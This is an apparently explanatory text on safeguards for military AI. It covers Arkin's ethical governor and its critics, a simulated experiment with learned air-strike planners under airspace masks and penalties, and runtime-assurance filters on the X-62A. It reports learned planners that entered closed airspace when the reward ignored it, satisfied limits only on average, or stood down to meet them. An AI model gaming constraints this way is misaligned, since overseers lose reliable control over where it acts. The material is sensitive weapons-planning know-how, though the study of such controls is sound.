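The governor's single gate combines checks that compare a position with a stored map and checks that depend on what the person or object at that position is.

| Check | What it needs | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target inside the kill zone? | Aim point and a stored boundary | Coordinates |
| Is a listed cemetery or hospital nearby? | Aim point and a stored list of sites | Coordinates |
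| Would the blast damage a listed building? | Release position, stored site and a model of the weapon | Coordinates |
| Is the target an enemy? | Identification from sensor data | Recognition |
| Has the target surrendered, or is it wounded? | Interpretation of posture and behaviour | Recognition |
| Is the expected civilian harm acceptable? | A count of the people nearby and a value for the target | Recognition and human judgment |

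Only the coordinate checks can be independent of learned components. Let $C=1$ if a shot passes every coordinate check, and $R=1$ if it passes every recognition check. The governor passes a shot only if $C=1$ and $R=1$, so every shot it passes has $C=1$, however $R$ is computed. If the coordinate checks meet the four conditions for a filter, their guarantee holds even when a neural network supplies $R$ and is wrong half the time. A learned check joined by "and" can only block more shots, whereas the learned self-defence exception to a no-fire area removed the guarantee because it was joined by "or".

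No similar guarantee exists for $R$. If the network mistakes a farmer outside every zone for a fighter, the governor can approve the shot.

Designers can easily lose this independence by accident. A drone can check for a hospital by coordinates, using a stored map, or by recognition, using a trained camera system. Arkin's cemetery rule mixes the two kinds of check, because it applies only when the target "is discriminated" *and* is near a cultural landmark. This does no harm in Arkin's algorithm, where an earlier step has already blocked targets of uncertain identity. In a weapon without that step, the rule would stop protecting the cemetery whenever recognition failed.

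### The objections and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence who wants a ban on autonomous targeting, objects that the governor can't apply its rules without facts about the target. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) calls it a "back-end system" that relies on perception software nobody has yet built. On its own, it can't tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. The law doesn't give programmers a usable definition of a civilian either, since Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the same difficulty for wars in which fighters don't wear uniforms.

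Arkin replies that robots will eventually have better sensors than soldiers and combine more information. A robot also doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can hold fire or move closer when the target is uncertain. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin thought battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away". Arkin favours a moratorium until then, followed by narrow missions such as guarding a demilitarized zone, and would keep these weapons out of counterinsurgencies.

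The restriction to narrow missions is the best of these replies, because the same software will flag a smaller share of civilians where few are present. Suppose a recognition system flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. In a town with 50 civilians for every fighter, about a third of the people it flags are civilians. On a closed frontier with 50 fighters for every civilian, about one in 4,750 of the people it flags is a civilian. *Robots and Respect* defends the intuition that autonomous targeting is ethically wrong, but it allows that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit.

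Proportionality is a harder problem for Arkin. Sharkey distinguishes deciding whether to strike from choosing the weapon and aim point that would do the least harm, which military software already helps with. Such software might reduce the deaths from a strike near a school from 200 children to 50, but someone must still decide whether to attack. Arkin's damage table relies on a person to set the acceptable harm for each level of necessity beforehand. The resulting answer can be out of date by the time the drone arrives, for instance if the convoy has broken down and no longer threatens anyone. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional.

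The governor's collateral damage routine looks for alternative strikes, so *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) isn't quite right that the governor merely constrains lethal actions proposed by another program and cannot generate lawful ones itself. The paper also criticizes the governor for not learning, but not learning is an advantage in a fixed gate.

The objection still has some merit. Suppose an enemy convoy has stopped to pull people out of a burning bus. If no prohibition covers rescues and the predicted harm is within the limit, the obligation to attack convoys applies. A human crew might hold fire for reasons nobody had thought to write down. Arkin would keep soldiers alongside the robots and let people override the robots during a mission. That seems right, but the judgment then comes from the people rather than the governor.

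### What later work built on the design

The most useful later designs for weapons gave the rules a narrower task. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, found Arkin's attempt to reason about everything the law permits "prone to difficulty". They proposed a weapon whose software would only abort a strike ordered by people, and only if it unexpectedly detected a protected site, a red cross emblem or a surrender. An enemy might disguise an emblem so that the software missed it, and Galliott and Scholz discuss experiments in which altered stop signs fooled one type of image recognition but not another. If the software missed an emblem, the strike would go ahead as it would have without the software, so the weapon would be no worse than an ordinary one unless commanders took more risks because they trusted it.

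The US Naval Postgraduate School worked mainly on mission orders. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) describes orders that both people and robots can read, with no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions written in. Software checks the orders for logical errors before launch. Each phase of a mission ends in success, failure or a constraint, so operators can test every branch of the plan, which nobody can do with a learned policy. The school tested its system on a search in which an underwater vehicle had to avoid off-limits regions.

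Later projects used similar architectures outside weapons. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, to a related ethical layer. Arkin's own laboratory reused the governor for a small robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver deteriorate. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) used a similar enforcer with nine rules on a care robot, and tested it in simulation and on a real robot. The enforcer added negligible delay, and its designers can easily add or remove rules. A weapon whose rules were this easy to change would need something like Arkin's two-key lock.

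*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) brings the idea of coded law back to military planning. It proposes tying AI systems to machine-readable legal documents, including military mission plans, that software evaluates at the time of each act. The architecture has deterministic clauses, which would suit a no-fire area, and clauses that need "semantic evaluation".

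## An experiment with a learned strike planner and closed airspace

Arkin's team tested their governor on a controller that they had set to attack every enemy it identified. In November 2026, Bagci and colleagues reported on planners that had instead learned to conduct air strikes from thousands of simulated missions. Some of these planners had a mask that removed routes through closed airspace, some had only a penalty for such routes, and one had neither. Bagci's team counted how often each kind of planner sent aircraft into closed airspace.

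### One choice among 8,640 plans

In each mission, a group of crewed strike aircraft waits 227 to 309 km from its targets, which surface-to-air missiles defend. The planner receives 304 numbers describing what a planning staff would know, including the believed positions of the defences and any closed airspace. It returns one complete plan with six parts:

- when a second flight attacks the air defences (before the strike aircraft leave, at the same time, or not at all)
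- which of 12 corridors the strike aircraft fly
- which of 12 corridors the second flight, called the suppression flight, uses
- whether the strike aircraft carry close-in or standoff weapons
- whether decoys fly ahead
- what share of the main air-defence sites may still be working when the strike aircraft decide whether to press on (five settings)

Multiplying the options gives 3 × 12 × 12 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 8,640 plans. Of these, 2,304 amount to standing down, because they send nobody against the air defences but require at least a quarter of the sites to be out of action before the strike goes ahead. A scripted program carries out the chosen plan in *Command: Modern Operations*, a wargame simulator that models individual aircraft, radars and missiles.

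Six terms then add up to the mission's reward:

| Outcome | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Share of the target value destroyed | up to +0.40 |
| Share of crewed aircraft that survive | up to +0.35 |
| Share of the mission that crewed aircraft spend within range of working defences | up to −0.10 |
| Expendable aircraft lost, measured against a set budget | up to −0.08 |
| Share of fuel that the surviving crewed aircraft use | up to −0.05 |
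| Weapons released on time | +0.02 |

Standing down earns about 0.34, nearly all of it for bringing everyone home.

A mission violates a limit if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if a survivor returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters closed airspace. Each mission has four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one is a violation. The reward has no term for closed airspace.

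Bagci and colleagues built five scenarios on real terrain with fictional sides. Two of them contain closed airspace. In Narrow Sea, a circle with a radius of 30 km blocks two of the 12 corridors to a coastal bunker. In North Fell, a border 75 km to the left of the direct track blocks four. The other three, Salt Pan, Basin Ridge and Long Reach, have no closed airspace, and the main danger is losing an aircraft.

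### When a 5% limit is only an average

A program can check before take-off whether a planned route crosses closed airspace, and a mask can remove every plan that fails the check. Aircraft losses and fuel use depend on how the mission unfolds, so a planner can only limit how often they exceed allowed levels. Bagci and colleagues distinguish a limit on the violation rate averaged over all missions from a limit that applies in every scenario, and they set both at 5%.

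Their example has two equally common situations, A and B, and three options.

| Option | Reward | Violations in A | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

A planner that ignores the limit chooses the risky plan in both situations. If the 5% limit applies to the average across situations, the planner does best by choosing the cautious plan in both, which leads to violations in exactly 5% of missions and a mean reward of 0.8. However, all of these violations occur in situation B, where crews face twice the stated risk. If the limit must hold for the plan chosen in each situation, the planner has to defer in B, and the mean reward drops to 0.55.

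Even a limit on each situation leaves the planner some leeway. In B, it could choose at random, with equal probability, between the cautious plan and deferring. This lowers the rate in B to 5% and raises the mean reward to 0.675, but crews that fly still face a 10% risk.

A limit on the average violation rate constrains each kind of mission less as the number of kinds grows. If 20 kinds of mission are equally common and only one has a forbidden area on its best route, an average limit of 5% allows the planner to enter that area on every mission of that kind.

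A learner also has to estimate these percentages from trials. To show with 95% confidence that a plan violates in at most 5% of missions, it needs $n$ clean missions in a row such that

$$0.95^{\,n} \le 0.05,$$

which means at least 59. A learner that backs away from a plan after its first few losses may never collect them. It then defers in both situations and has a perfect safety record.

### Seven learners

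Bagci and colleagues trained seven learners three times each, from different random starting points, with 8,000 simulated missions per run. They tested each of the 21 trained planners on 200 new variations of every scenario, for a total of 3,000 test missions per learner. They ran the whole test twice. In one version the planner returned its most probable plan, the one a staff tool would recommend. In the other it drew a plan at random according to its learned probabilities, as a tool might to offer alternatives.

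| Learner | How it treats the limits | Mask | Reward (recommended plans) | Violations in 3,000 (recommended) | Violations in 3,000 (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | No | 0.686 | 1,325 | 1,286 |
| PPO-Lag | Penalty that rises while the average rate exceeds 5% | No | 0.581 | 12 | 174 |
| PPO-Lag+M | The same penalty | Yes | 0.570 | 203 | 237 |
| CPO | Checks each training update against the average limit | No | 0.497 | 50 | 153 |
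| FOCOPS | Simpler version of a similar update | No | 0.500 | 12 | 87 |
| ASCPO | Limits an upper estimate of the risk | No | 0.349 | 25 | 540 |
| HardNet-PPO | Learned risk screen | Yes | 0.574 | 16 | 19 |

The mask covers only the strike aircraft's corridor.

### Entries into closed airspace

Of the unconstrained learner's 1,325 violations with recommended plans, 1,000 were entries into closed airspace. It crossed the border in all 600 of its North Fell missions and flew through the closed circle in 400 of its 600 Narrow Sea missions. These 1,000 entries come from five decisions, because each trained planner returned the same plan for all 200 variations of a scenario. Still, five of the six decisions led into closed airspace, because corridors through it scored slightly higher than the open ones the learner found, and nothing in the reward discouraged using them. In the sixth, the planner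 chose a corridor on the far side of Narrow Sea to stay away from an enemy frigate, and that corridor happened to be open.

The penalty worked better than one might expect from the arithmetic. None of PPO-Lag's recommended plans led to an entry into closed airspace, since all 12 violations by those plans came in scenarios without any. Its sampled plans led to entries in 76 of 3,000 missions, or about 6% of the 1,200 missions that had closed airspace. Most of these came from one of the three trained planners, which had 58 entries in 200 North Fell missions.

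The penalty was large enough. As shown below, staying on the open side of the border reduced the reward by about 0.035. The penalty started at 1.0 per violation, nearly 30 times as much, and was still rising when training ended. Training had not finished moving probability away from the closed corridors. More training would probably have helped, but a network of this type gives every unmasked option a probability above zero, however long it trains.

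Other recent experiments with zone penalties have had similar results. In *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps*, Aghazadeh, Malekzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to design drone flights over Milan that spend the most time where demand is highest. With one no-fly zone, a penalty cut the share of the flight inside it from 2.27% to 0.011%. With four zones, the share fell from 1.56% to 0.189%, or about seven seconds in an hour of flight. Adding a second penalty, for energy use, raised the share inside the four zones to 11.9%. A designer who only wanted to save battery could therefore greatly weaken the protection without changing the zone penalty.

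In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small drone had to reach moving goals inside a bounded arena. A learner penalized for approaching or crossing the boundary gave up safety for a higher return, though more careful tuning might have improved its results. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a penalty with a mask in a toy grid where an agent can slip into lava. The agent with only the penalty learned to score reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training, while agents with a mask fell in only a few times.

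Neither of the masked strike planners entered closed airspace in any of its 6,000 test missions. Only 2,400 of each planner's missions had closed airspace, and in many of those the aircraft never took off, so the test was less demanding than it sounds. The number of missions hardly matters for the choice of strike corridor, though, because the mask gives closed corridors a probability of zero.

The suppression flight's corridor, by contrast, has no mask. Whether this flight strays over a border depends on how the attack on the air defences develops, so Bagci and colleagues left that to the learned part of the system. In the two scenarios with closed airspace, HardNet-PPO's most frequently recommended plans did not include a suppression flight. The system's clean record is therefore very little evidence of what would happen if one flew.

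### Planned routes and actual routes

The mask checks the planned route, so it protects the zone only if the aircraft stays close enough to that route. Bagci and colleagues vary the positions of targets and defences, but they don't list any variation that introduces errors in the aircraft's knowledge of its own position.

Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did include such errors. They simulated a spacecraft that photographs a satellite from many angles while trying to stay outside a 30-metre-radius sphere around it. One planned path grazed the sphere, and with realistic navigation and thrust errors the spacecraft entered it on 62% of attempts. A planner that accepted only paths with a planned clearance of at least 35 metres still entered the sphere on 1.14% of its transfers. A learned policy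 with a penalty on actual entries reduced this to 0.47% while photographing about as much of the satellite.

The five-metre margin was too small for the errors, so this result does not show that the penalty works better than the fixed rule. Carer and Abdin assume a typical velocity error of 5 millimetres per second, and a transfer can last 1,800 seconds. If we ignore the curvature of the orbit, that error alone moves the spacecraft nine metres over such a transfer. A wider margin would have prevented more entries but left fewer usable viewpoints.

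A strike planner trained with a mask probably also needs that mask for as long as it is in use. Bagci and colleagues did not test their planners with the mask switched off, but Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) ran that test on game-playing agents in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In Craftax, an agent trained with a mask throughout scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it, though that mask enforced rules about when a player may open a door or descend a staircase, not zones on a map.

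### What the closed airspace cost

In North Fell, the unconstrained planners scored between 0.692 and 0.704 by crossing the border. HardNet-PPO's planners stayed on the open side and scored between 0.658 and 0.669. Bagci and colleagues estimate that staying out lowered the score by about 0.035.

A difference of 0.035 in the study's score equals about 9% of the target value, or slightly more than half the loss of one of the six aircraft. It is about a tenth of what the unconstrained planners gained by flying the mission instead of standing down. Some of the difference may arise because HardNet-PPO also had to limit its losses.

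In Narrow Sea, the unconstrained planners scored about 0.71 by flying through the closed circle and 0.693 by the open route, so access to the circle added less than 0.02. The masked planners scored only about 0.35, because they stood down or flew a strike that destroyed nothing. Failing to find the good open route lowered their scores about 20 times as much as losing access to the circle did.

Both zones left at least eight corridors open. A zone across the only usable approach would rule out the mission, and commanders would be under much more pressure to shrink or lift it.

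Closed airspace is also simpler to protect than a no-fire area. The study counts only the time crewed aircraft spend inside, so a cruise missile released outside the circle could fly through it without breaking the limit. The planner doesn't pick aim points either, since the scripted program assigns weapons to targets. A mask for a no-fire area would need a model of weapon effects as well as a route check.

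Civilians do not appear in the reward or in the limits. A plan that destroyed the bunker and a crowded apartment block beside it would get the same score as one that destroyed only the bunker.

### Aircraft lost on permitted routes

PPO-Lag+M had the mask and never entered closed airspace, but its recommended plans violated a limit in 203 of 3,000 missions. Of these, 192 were Basin Ridge missions that lost crewed aircraft. One of its three trained planners returned the same plan in all five scenarios. That plan broke no limit in four of them, but it lost aircraft in 153 of 200 Basin Ridge missions.

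PPO-Lag, the same learner without the mask, had only 12 violations. Basin Ridge has no closed airspace, so the mask had nothing to block there, and with only three training runs per learner, luck could easily explain the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the mask made flying more dangerous. The mask worked as intended, but it only blocks closed airspace and doesn't affect whether an open route leads past a missile battery.

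Bagci and colleagues found the same problem with a fixed, hand-written rule that always took the open high-altitude route farthest from the known defences. It lost aircraft in 194 of 200 Basin Ridge missions. They had written the rule for an earlier set of scenarios, so this is a weak test of hand-written planning in general, but it shows that staying out of a forbidden area and choosing a survivable route are separate problems for any planner.

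Some planners had a low average violation rate but a high rate in one area, as in the example with situations A and B. Another of PPO-Lag+M's planners violated in 3.9% of its recommended missions overall, within the 5% limit, but all of those violations were in Basin Ridge, where the rate was 19.5%. One of CPO's planners averaged 3.4%, with 17% in Salt Pan and none elsewhere, so its average greatly understated the risk for a crew flying in Salt Pan.

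### A learned screen called "certified"

HardNet-PPO adds a risk screen to the mask. Five small neural networks, trained on different resamples of the missions flown so far, each predict the probability $\hat c_j(s,a)$ that plan $a$ will violate a limit in situation $s$. A plan passes if its strike corridor is open and

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,5} \hat c_j(s,a) \le \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is 5% during training. Standing down always passes, so the planner never runs out of options. Every plan that fails gets a probability of zero.

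Bagci and colleagues call the plans that pass "certified", but they say this is not a formal guarantee. All five networks can be wrong about the same plan, and even with perfect predictions the screen would admit plans that go wrong one time in 20. Only the screen's map check on the strike corridor amounts to a proof. A plan must pass both checks, as in Arkin's governor, so a bad risk prediction can't reopen a closed corridor.

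During the first 6,000 training missions, the learner may try plans that fail the risk check, but only under a ration. If it has flown $n$ missions in a scenario and violated a limit in $v$ of them, it may explore only while

$$v < 0.05\,(n+1).$$

One violation therefore uses up about 20 missions' worth of exploration. The last 2,000 missions use only plans that pass, and the procedure uses the results to recalibrate the threshold for each scenario. In one Salt Pan run, 21 of 400 calibration missions violated a limit, and the procedure cut the threshold from 5% to 1.3%. In the tests, that planner's recommended plans violated a limit in five of 200 missions, and its sampled plans did so in one.

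Calibration doesn't make the screen a proof either, because the planner keeps changing while calibration runs, and the procedure picks and checks each threshold on the same missions. The evidence has to come from the separate tests, where the results were good. HardNet-PPO had violations in 16 of 3,000 missions with recommended plans and in 19 of 3,000 with sampled plans. None of its planners exceeded six violations in 200 missions, or 3%, in any scenario.

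Bagci and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the true violation rate. With 200 missions, four or fewer violations are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. HardNet-PPO met this standard in 27 of 30 tests, and the other three were inconclusive. These figures apply to new variations of the five scenarios it trained on. The researchers did not test it on a sixth scenario, for which the risk networks would have no training data.

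In the recommended plans, the screen did no better than the ordinary penalty methods, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, which each had 12 violations. In the sampled plans, the screen had 19 violations, compared with 174 for PPO-Lag and 87 for FOCOPS. A staff that asks for alternatives would therefore gain a lot from the screen, though it would add little for a staff that looks only at the top recommendation.

### Standing down as a way to satisfy the limits

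A planner can satisfy every limit by keeping the aircraft on the ground, and in Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea the learned planners often did. Excluding ASCPO, which never learned much beyond standing down, the constrained learners produced 30 recommendations for these two scenarios. In 23 of them, the strike didn't go ahead. Only three destroyed something without breaking any limit in 200 missions.

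Good plans did exist. One plan in Basin Ridge sent the strike aircraft along the leftmost route at low level to release glide bombs, with no suppression flight, and it violated no limits in 200 missions. It was hard to find because similar plans were deadly. When the strike aircraft flew the same route at high altitude and the suppression flight attacked at the same time, the force lost at least one crewed aircraft in 192 of 200 missions.

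The unconstrained learner found the good plan in two of its three runs, after a phase in which about two thirds of its Basin Ridge missions violated a limit. HardNet-PPO's ration ruled out such a phase. In one run, it sent the strike ahead in only 58 of 1,200 exploratory missions, and 55 of those ended in a violation. In another, it did so in 64, and 54 ended in a violation. In both runs it never came near 59 clean missions and settled on standing down. In the remaining run, it found the good plan early, under the same ration, and then flew it in nearly every calibration mission without a violation. Bagci and colleagues suspect that something similar held back the penalty learners, but did not establish this.

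The ration would make sense for a system that learns from real flights, but it seems an odd choice for training in a simulator, where a lost aircraft wastes only three or four seconds of computing. It might be better to let the learner crash as often as training requires and apply the screen only to the plans it eventually recommends.

None of the 14,567 test missions that stayed on the ground violated a limit, but 386 of the 1,695 that launched and did not get past the decision point did (about 23%). Reporting both groups together as "deferred" would make turning back look much safer than it was.

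A strike can also go ahead and achieve nothing. In Narrow Sea, one HardNet-PPO planner sent its aircraft out in all 200 missions, broke no limit and destroyed no targets. An unconstrained planner destroyed 87% of the target value with a plan that differed only in sending the suppression flight at the same time. The screen checked the plan's risk but not whether it would work.

The drone experiments have the same problem. With some of the methods that Aghazadeh and colleagues compared, drones never entered a no-fly zone over Milan, but only because they barely covered the city. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a drone had to fly through mazes. Adding a safety filter after training let it finish one route where it had previously hit a wall, but reduced successful arrivals across the mazes overall. In one case, the drone stopped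 partway.

A recommendation to stand down could mean that no acceptable plan exists or that the learner hasn't found one yet. The planning staff can't tell which from the recommendation, and the violation record looks the same in both cases. More simulated missions can help only in the second case.

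## Backup controllers over learned pilots in flight tests

Bagci and colleagues could check a strike route against closed airspace before takeoff. A learned pilot issues new commands many times a second, so the check has to run during the flight. The aircraft needs a command at every moment, even when the check rejects one, so engineers pair the check with a simple backup controller that flies the aircraft when the learned pilot proposes something unsafe. They call this combination runtime assurance.

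The best-known test aircraft for learned pilots is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new flight controls.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The flights grew out of simulations that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency, ran in 2020. Eight teams entered AI agents in these AlphaDogfight Trials, and the winning agent beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built the simulator.

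In December 2022, AI agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flew the X-62A on 12 test flights, AFRL reports. DARPA's agents practised close-range dogfights against simulated opponents, while AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. In a Defense Department video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the head of the Test Pilot School said that machine-learning agents had never controlled a fighter's flight path before. The agents' missiles and guns existed only in software.

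In September 2023 the agents fought F-16s flown by human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, says that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the gap would have closed in just over a second.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a contractor's account, describes agents that learned by reinforcement in millions of simulated dogfights a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could have learned to win with turns that would damage a real F-16. The programme added such a rule before the live flights. Pilots then found that the agents closed in too aggressively for a gun shot,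 and engineers trained them to control their closing speed according to range. Such training, like a penalty, changes what an agent tends to do but does not rule out any behaviour.

Several protections worked outside the agents:

| Protection | What it did |
|---|---|
| Safety trips | Monitored more than 200 limits. Near a limit, they disengaged the agent, stabilized the aircraft and gave control to the safety pilot |
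| Training rules | Set a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, as criteria for breaking off an engagement |
| Safety pilots | Could disengage the agent at any time, independently of its software |

The Air Current reports that the safety trips date from the late 1990s and that the team left them unchanged when it installed the agents. AFRL says the agents stayed within real airspace boundaries, but does not say whether a safety trip, a training rule or a pilot would have stopped an agent that strayed outside them.

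Because the trips did not depend on the agent, engineers could replace it within hours without new airworthiness checks, which is a large practical advantage of this kind of protection. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight still counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, even though the pilots were handing the jet to "completely unproven robots".

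The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. DARPA said in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Officials have not disclosed how often the agents won.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Kohler counts 21 test flights in all, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. Even if 21 flights had all used the same agent under the same conditions, a record of no takeovers would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true takeover rate of up to 13% of flights. Neither account gives the number of times the automatic trips disengaged an agent, which would be a better measure of how much the agents needed them.

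Later tests have covered a wider range of conditions. According to the U.S. Air Force, its secretary rode in the front seat of the X-62A in May 2024 while agents manoeuvred against a simulated threat, and neither person aboard touched the controls. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the aircraft did not yet integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Later, in April 2026, agents used live infrared sensor data to intercept an airborne target, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Aviationist (2026) describes tests of AI for evading missiles, again with pilots aboard who can disengage it.

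### How runtime assurance works

The X-62A's safety trips end by handing the aircraft to a person. A full runtime assurance system has to manage without one. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a safety filter between the main controller and the vehicle, which engineers design separately from the main controller. In its simplest form it has four parts:

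1. A safe set contains every state (position, speed, heading and bank angle) from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits for good.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the learned agent's latest command would produce.
3. A switching rule passes the command if the predicted state is in the safe set, and otherwise gives control to the backup.
4. A trusted backup controller flies a manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to analyse, such as a level turn away from the boundary.

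An aircraft can be on the permitted side of a boundary and already too close to turn away, so the safe set $S$ has to be smaller than the set $C$ of all permitted states:

$$S = \{x : \phi_b(t,x) \in C \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0\},$$

where $\phi_b(t,x)$ is the state that the backup would reach $t$ seconds after taking over in state $x$.

An aircraft that starts in $S$ then stays in $S$, so engineers call the set invariant. At each check, either the learned command leads to another state in $S$, or the backup takes over. The backup also leads to a state in $S$, because from there it can continue the same manoeuvre. Since every state in $S$ is permitted, the aircraft never crosses the boundary. Like the guarantee for a filter on a weapon, the argument holds for any learned agent, provided that the monitor's predictions are right and the safe set allows for errors in the reported position.

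Take an aircraft at 200 metres per second whose backup turns with a radius of 2 kilometres. The radius of a level turn is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\varphi},$$

where $V$ is the speed, $g$ is gravity and $\varphi$ is the bank angle. This turn needs a bank of about 64 degrees and subjects the pilot to about 2.3 g. If the aircraft is heading straight at the boundary, it travels a full radius towards it before it is flying parallel, so it must begin the turn at least 2 kilometres out. Each second of delay, while the computer reacts and the wings roll, adds 200 metres. With two seconds of delay, the backup has to take over at 2.4 kilometres.

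A shallower approach needs less room. If the aircraft meets the boundary at an angle $\theta$ and flies straight during a delay of $\tau$ seconds, the distance it needs is

$$d = R(1-\cos\theta) + V\tau\sin\theta.$$

An approach at 30 degrees, with the same two-second delay, needs about 470 metres. Doubling the speed at the same bank angle quadruples the turn radius to 8 kilometres. A fixed buffer of 2.4 kilometres would therefore be needlessly wide for a slow or shallow approach and far too narrow for a fast one.

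The computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre only for a limited time, so it checks that the aircraft ends up in a condition it can hold. Flying directly away works for a single straight boundary, but in an enclosed area the aircraft eventually reaches the opposite side. A holding circle avoids this if it fits inside the area, and in this example it is 4 kilometres across. Fuel limits how long the aircraft can circle, so from any state in a real safe set, the aircraft must also be able to get home.

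### A geofence in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a filter on the X-62A in September 2024. It supervised a human test pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. Its backup was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. Instead of switching abruptly, the filter mixed the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}.$$

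Here $h$ measures how far inside the safe set the aircraft is, and $\beta$ sets how suddenly the backup takes control. Deep inside the set, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge it reaches 1 and the backup has full control.

The system completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the aircraft behind a geofence while the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the geofence, and it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in an altitude test. In one ten-minute run, it enforced both the geofence and the altitude floor through several attempts to violate them.

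The aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The filter had limited the commanded load correctly, but the real actuators did not respond exactly as its simple model predicted. Singletary and colleagues point out that a margin or a better model would fix this. Their model also leaves out wind. The quarter turn in the worked example above takes about 16 seconds, and in that time a 20-metre-per-second wind would push the aircraft more than 300 metres towards the boundary.

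A hostile human pilot is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a bad learned agent. The argument doesn't depend on who gives the commands, but a network could reverse them many times a second, faster than a pilot can move a stick, and provoke responses that the simple model omits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a network trained by reinforcement learning in control of a simulated X-62A and used runtime assurance to steer it clear of another aircraft. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School used the real X-62A to evaluate rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. The Air Force's account includes no performance figures for those rules.

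### Shielding, the discrete version

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to systems that engineers can describe with a finite number of states, such as a robot on a grid. Its shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from (an action mask) or overwrites the learner's choice only when it is unsafe (an output filter).

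*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that stays within safe states whatever the environment does. A computer can find these states by elimination. It starts with all permitted states, removes any from which every action might lead outside the list, and repeats until nothing more drops out:

$$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k\}.$$

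Suppose a quadcopter flies along a row of cells. At each step it can change its speed by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. In state $(d,v)$, the quadcopter has $d$ cells left before the boundary and is moving towards it at speed $v$. The first round removes $(0,2)$, because the quadcopter crosses the boundary even if it brakes to speed 1. The second round removes $(2,3)$, because braking leads to $(0,2)$. But $(3,3)$ remains, because braking at every step takes the quadcopter through $(1,2)$ and $(0,1)$ to a stop in the last permitted cell.

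This method considers every possible manoeuvre, so it can allow states that a single fixed backup would have to rule out. But the number of states becomes very large. With 100 values for each of eight variables, there are $10^{16}$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put the limit for a comparable exact method at six continuous variables. Singletary and colleagues' aircraft model has eight, which helps explain why they simulated one backup turn instead.

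### When the filter comes off

Engineers often train a policy with its filter switched on so that the robot doesn't wreck itself while learning. The policy may then rely on the filter. This matters for weapons because filters can fail and commanders can lift no-fire zones.

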